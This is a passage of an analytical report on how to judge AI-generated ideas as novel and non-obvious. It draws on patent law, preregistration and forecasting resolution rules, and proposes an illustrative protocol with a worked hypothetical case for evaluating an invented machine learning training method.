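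Outcomes would eventually show which forecast was right, because research could exceed 10 times its old speed only if AI helped with the ideas or the estimate of a tenth was wrong. But at 9 times the old speed, a year's progress would take about six weeks, leaving little time to prepare for anything faster. Tests such as Epoch's invention experiment and the shadow evaluations can provide evidence about ideas sooner, though so far they have covered only three research problems in total.

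## What would a criterion fixed in advance look like?

To test whether AI can supply ideas, an evaluator needs to write down what will count as a new idea before seeing any. Patent examiners, experimental scientists and forecasters already judge by rules fixed in advance, and an evaluator can borrow from all three.

### Non-obviousness in patent law

Simonton took the idea of non-obviousness from US patent law. Examiners judge it by following the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024). They first establish three facts that the Supreme Court listed in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966): what earlier work (the "prior art") contained, how the invention differs from it, and how much skill people in the field ordinarily had. They then decide whether a person of ordinary skill would have found the invention obvious just before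 the application's filing date.

Examiners assume that this imaginary person knew the relevant earlier work, including work from other fields that bears on the problem, and had ordinary creativity. Such a person can fit several earlier patents together, so a combination of known parts is probably obvious if it does only what one would expect of those parts. A combination with an unpredictable result can still qualify. This test would be a fair way to handle the complaint that OpenAI's unit distance disproof used only known methods. The examiner would ask whether a competent specialist could have predicted that those methods would work on that problem.

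The examiner has read the solution, so hindsight is a constant danger. A guide by the law firm Finnegan quotes the official remedy, which is to step back to when the invention was "unknown and just before it was made". In Fischhoff's experiments, people could not ignore an outcome they knew, so this instruction probably does little by itself. An applicant can also show that the field had long needed a solution, that others had tried and failed, or that the result was unexpected. Such evidence should help more, because it doesn't depend on how natural the solution seems now.

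As a stricter safeguard, courts once looked for a teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led someone to a combination before they called it obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lower court had applied this test too rigidly and had worried too much about hindsight. Many obvious steps never appear in print because nobody thinks them worth writing down, so strictly requiring written evidence can make routine work look inventive. Examiners may now use common sense if they explain their reasoning on the record. This avoids some absurd verdicts but gives examiners more room to disagree.

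### Preregistration

Scientists preregister a study by depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data. The plan states the hypothesis, the sample size, the outcome to measure and the statistical test. Without a plan, a researcher could measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, and report whichever one does. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Readers can't detect this selective reporting from the finished paper alone, but they can by comparing the paper with its plan.

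Scientists may still run analyses they didn't plan. They report these as exploratory, and someone then has to confirm the findings with new data. Separating exploration from confirmation would also have helped in Epoch AI's test of invented training methods, where both agents repeated nearly identical runs. An agent could have explored without limit, and the evaluator would have counted only a fixed number of new runs at the end.

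Sakana AI made a similar commitment about a paper written by its system AI Scientist-v2. According to State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, the paper passed the review threshold of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, and Sakana AI then withdrew it under a protocol agreed beforehand. The protocol settled what would happen to the paper, but the reviewers still had to judge its quality. Evaluators can decide in advance how to measure an idea, but they can't describe an idea that nobody has had yet.

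### Resolution rules of forecasting questions

Forecasters have to decide in advance what would count as an event happening, even though it may never happen. Each question has resolution rules that specify what evidence will settle it. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later, never editing the wording and giving a reason for every grade (State of AI Report, 2026).

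In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that "open-ended agents" would make a "meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from hypothesis to paper. Its essay *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, published before the prediction was graded, set out what would count. People could choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but could not supply the central idea. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. It fell just short because people had chosen the problem and written the program that scored the answers.

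State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "partial" because three groups had reported discoveries, but experts did not broadly agree that these were significant. That is a reasonable basis for the grade, since the essay had asked for results that scientists take seriously. But neither the prediction nor the essay specified how many scientists had to agree, or by when. "Partial" is also a convenient grade when the rule is unclear. The authors gave it to five of their ten predictions from 2025, and never to more than two in any earlier year. They grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of partials.

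An even vaguer rule led to a dispute on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. Traders were betting on whether AI would make a major scientific discovery by 2030, meaning work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Some argued that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already qualified because it had won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize, and one trader asked for clearer criteria. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, but even that leaves room for argument because the prize went to the people who built the program.

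The most ambitious attempt to define an insight in a resolution rule is in Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* The AI must have found the main breakthrough on its own, and a summary of the breakthrough must fit into 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. The summary must also be good enough that a mathematician in the same area, given it a few years earlier, would probably have solved the conjecture within a year without any AI more advanced than that of 2015.

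This rule rightly treats an idea that lets other people finish the job as more than a correct answer. It would exclude a proof made of a million unrelated cases. But the test can't be run as written, because nobody can send a summary into the past. An evaluator could instead give the summary to mathematicians who haven't seen the proof, but few of those remain after a famous result. The one-year limit is also a problem. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were very long, a mathematician might understand its main idea and still need more than a year to work out the rest.

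Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has a better rule for importance. Like METR, its creator used an existing list, Wikipedia's list of open conjectures as it stood on 1 August 2025, which includes the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The rule for human help is weaker. In a collaboration, the AI must have done over 90 per cent of the work, but the creator didn't specify how to measure work. Claude probably did far more than 90 per cent of the work on the Riemann hypothesis if work means lines of formal proof, but Alpöge's share was much larger if it includes choosing the direction.

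Even a carefully worded criterion can prove ambiguous when an unexpected result arrives. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians at OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The official problem accepts a proof of either smoothness or breakdown. But Solflare's betting contract, *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, requires a "positive proof" and excludes a "counterexample or disproof", so traders could argue about which of these a blow-up is.

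The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only when two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it (*Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2018). The delay gives people time to find mistakes and earlier work.

Another option is to name a judge and accept the verdict. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers as good as those the leading journal *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI gets $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed guidance, and Litt decides. Litt has a stake in the answer, but he seems willing to rule against himself. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI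 and Math* (2026) quotes him saying he now expects to lose, although he had given 3:1 odds. The standard still depends mainly on Litt's own judgment, so a second judge could apply the same terms and disagree.

### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below combines these practices for one task, inventing a machine learning method. It is this report's own example, and nobody has tried it. It follows Jordanous's advice to state a definition of creativity and derive tests from it, and it uses Simonton's definition.

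The task is to reduce the computing needed to train a small language model to a set score. The best known method takes 1,000 hours on one graphics chip (GPU). Before anyone starts, the evaluator publishes these rules:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit of judgement | The smallest part of an entry that keeps at least 80% of its saving |
| Reference corpus | Papers, theses and public code dated before 1 January 2027 |
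| Utility | *u* is the saving divided by 20%, up to a maximum of 1; the unit must save at least 10%, so *u* must be at least 0.5 |
| Originality | *p* must be at most 0.05 |
| Non-obviousness | *v* must be at most 0.3 |
| Human help | People may state the task, supply code and computers, and repair faults, but may not suggest ideas or choose between them |
| Earlier work | Anyone may submit a possible match for six months after the idea becomes public |

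The rule about the unit exists because both agents in Epoch's test wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect. Separate limits for *p*, *u* and *v* prevent a very high score on one from hiding a failure on another. Human researchers may enter under the same rules, and they too must keep a log that includes any suggestions from colleagues.

To estimate *p*, the evaluator gives the task to 40 experts, who write five proposals each, and to several earlier AI models, which write 300 in all. Both groups do this before any entry is public. Judges then count how many proposals contain the same idea as the entry. Two ideas are the same if they use the same information to change the same part of training. The evaluator also fixes this level of description in advance. The protocol uses whichever group's *p* is higher, because an idea that either group produces easily is not very original.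 Simonton defines *p* for the individual solver. The protocol uses a reference group instead, much as patent law uses a person of ordinary skill instead of the inventor.

To set *v*, 15 machine learning researchers read a description of the idea and estimate the probability that it will save at least 10 per cent. They do this before the evaluator runs the final test and without seeing the entrant's own experiments. *v* is the median of their estimates. The *FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus describes a similar method that also gives more weight to recent forecasts. The researchers judge 19 other ideas at the same time, including some that the entrants had tried and dropped, so they can't assume that an idea works because someone submitted it.

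An assistant rewrites every entry in the same format and removes anything that identifies the author. Five judges compare the ideas independently, and a majority decides whether two ideas match.

### One made-up case

Suppose an entry makes four changes to training and saves 14 per cent of the compute. The evaluator tests the changes separately and finds that one of them, a replay rule, saves 12 per cent by itself. The rule shows the model an old example again whenever an internal signal predicts that the model is about to forget it. It keeps 12 ÷ 14, or 86 per cent, of the saving, so it is the unit. Its utility is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

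The same idea appears in one of the experts' 200 proposals (0.005) and six of the models' 300 (0.02), so *p* is 0.02. The forecasters' median is 0.2. The replay rule meets all three limits, and its score on Simonton's formula is 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.47. In the fourth month someone finds a 2019 thesis that used the same signal to decide when to stop training. Four of the five judges see no match, because the thesis changed a different part of training, so the idea still passes.

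Some choices affect this verdict much more than others. Using only the experts' *p* would raise the score only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48. But if the evaluator had described ideas as broadly as "show the model old examples again", perhaps 90 of the 300 model proposals would match. That would make *p* 0.3, and the idea would fail. It would also fail if the forecasters had seen the result first and, with hindsight, put *v* at 0.7.

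The other 19 ideas help check the forecasters' accuracy. If the forecasters' estimates average 0.2, they expect four of the 20 ideas to work. Three or five successes would be unremarkable. If 12 worked, the forecasters would clearly have known too little about the subject, and a low *v* would be evidence of their ignorance rather than of a surprising idea.

### Hard cases

Suppose someone finds the replay rule itself in a neglected paper from 2021. The idea is not H-novel, whatever its *p* and *v*. If the system had no access to the paper, the evaluator can still report an independent rediscovery, and the low *p* and *v* are evidence that the rediscovery was difficult. The same applies if the paper turns up in the ninth month, because the six-month period only determines when the evaluator announces a verdict.

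A huge search that succeeds is harder to judge. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents and 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of output for its proof. Under US patent law, how an invention was made can't count against it, and the protocol follows the same principle. But suppose a system makes 10,000 random changes to the training code, each with a one in 1,000 chance of saving 10 per cent. About ten would work, and all ten could pass, because experts would almost never propose them and forecasters would expect each to fail.

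If blind trial and error doesn't count as insight, the evaluator could also require the author, human or machine, to predict in which of ten new settings the method will still work. Someone guessing by coin flip would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of understanding.

The Navier–Stokes case also shows how hard it is to define human help. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which gave it a reason to keep searching. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen this work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use had improved its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement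 on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. A rule that covered only prompts would miss the rumour and any effect of the training data.

Sometimes an idea is correct but its value appears only ten years later. Suppose the replay rule saves only 2 per cent on small models in 2027 (*u* = 0.1), then 16 per cent on much larger ones in 2037 (*u* = 0.8). Its score would rise from 0.08 to 0.63. The evaluator can reuse the *p* and *v* from 2027, which nobody could reconstruct after a decade of hindsight. But the plan should list the later tests, or the idea's supporters could keep trying new settings until one gave a good result.

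The first verdict remains true if it has a date, because the idea had not proved useful by 2027. The State of AI Report treats early predictions this way. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It graded this a miss in 2019 and has kept the grade, although chips were central to export controls by 2022.

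The protocol can't assess a new concept that answers no stated question, because it has no way to measure the concept's utility. The evaluator should then report "not assessed" instead of "no". This gap mattered less for the results AI had produced by August 2026. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's advances in mathematics into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and both kinds answer questions people had already asked. An evaluator could treat a new concept as an exploratory finding that needs confirmation. For example, the evaluator could teach the concept to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and see whether they solve more of a new set of problems than the other half.

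Finally, a model may be the only competent judge of its own idea. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six problems in the first round of First Proof, but that experts already disagreed about one of the solutions. In machine learning, anyone can still measure *u* by running the code. But people who don't understand an idea can't recognise it among other proposals, and as forecasters they may give it a low chance because it makes no sense to them. An incomprehensible idea would therefore score very well on both originality and non-obviousness.

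The evaluator can prevent this by testing whether the forecasters and judges understand the description, and reporting *p* and *v* as unknown if they don't. Models from other developers could replace the human forecasters and judges once they have agreed with human experts on ideas that people can understand, though that agreement may not extend to ideas that no human can follow.

### What remains a convention

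No experiment can show that the limit for *p* should be 0.05 rather than 0.02, or that earlier AI models belong in the reference group. An evaluator could try the protocol on past methods and choose limits that separate the methods experts call inventive from the ones they call routine. But the limits would then reproduce the experts' standard, including any prejudices in it. The level of description, which decided the made-up case, has the same problem.

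Whether to require understanding also depends partly on how one defines "discovery". Duede and Friedman describe a "Cognitivist" view on which a discoverer needs capacities such as competence or awareness of their own thinking. They reject this view and argue that discovery depends on dealing successfully with gaps in knowledge. An evaluator who agrees with them has less reason to add the prediction test. A forecaster may still want it, because a system that understands its method is more likely to produce another.

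Transformational creativity causes a deeper problem, because a low *p* does not distinguish an idea that breaks the existing rules from an unlikely one within them, or either from nonsense. If none of the experts' 200 proposals contains a given idea, *p* could be anything from zero to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger sample would lower this upper limit but would not help tell the three apart. The format for comparing ideas also assumes the existing rules. If a chemist before Kekulé had asked for proposed structures of benzene, each written as a list of carbon atoms from one end of the chain to the other, nobody could have entered the right answer, because a ring has no ends.

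An evaluator can add a category for ideas that don't fit the format, but can't specify in advance what will belong in it without already having the new rules. The evaluator can instead fix a procedure that sets who will examine such an idea, what evidence they will see, and how long they will wait. The Clay Mathematics Institute's requirement of general acceptance after two years is an example. Judges would still have to decide, after seeing the idea, whether it was a transformation.
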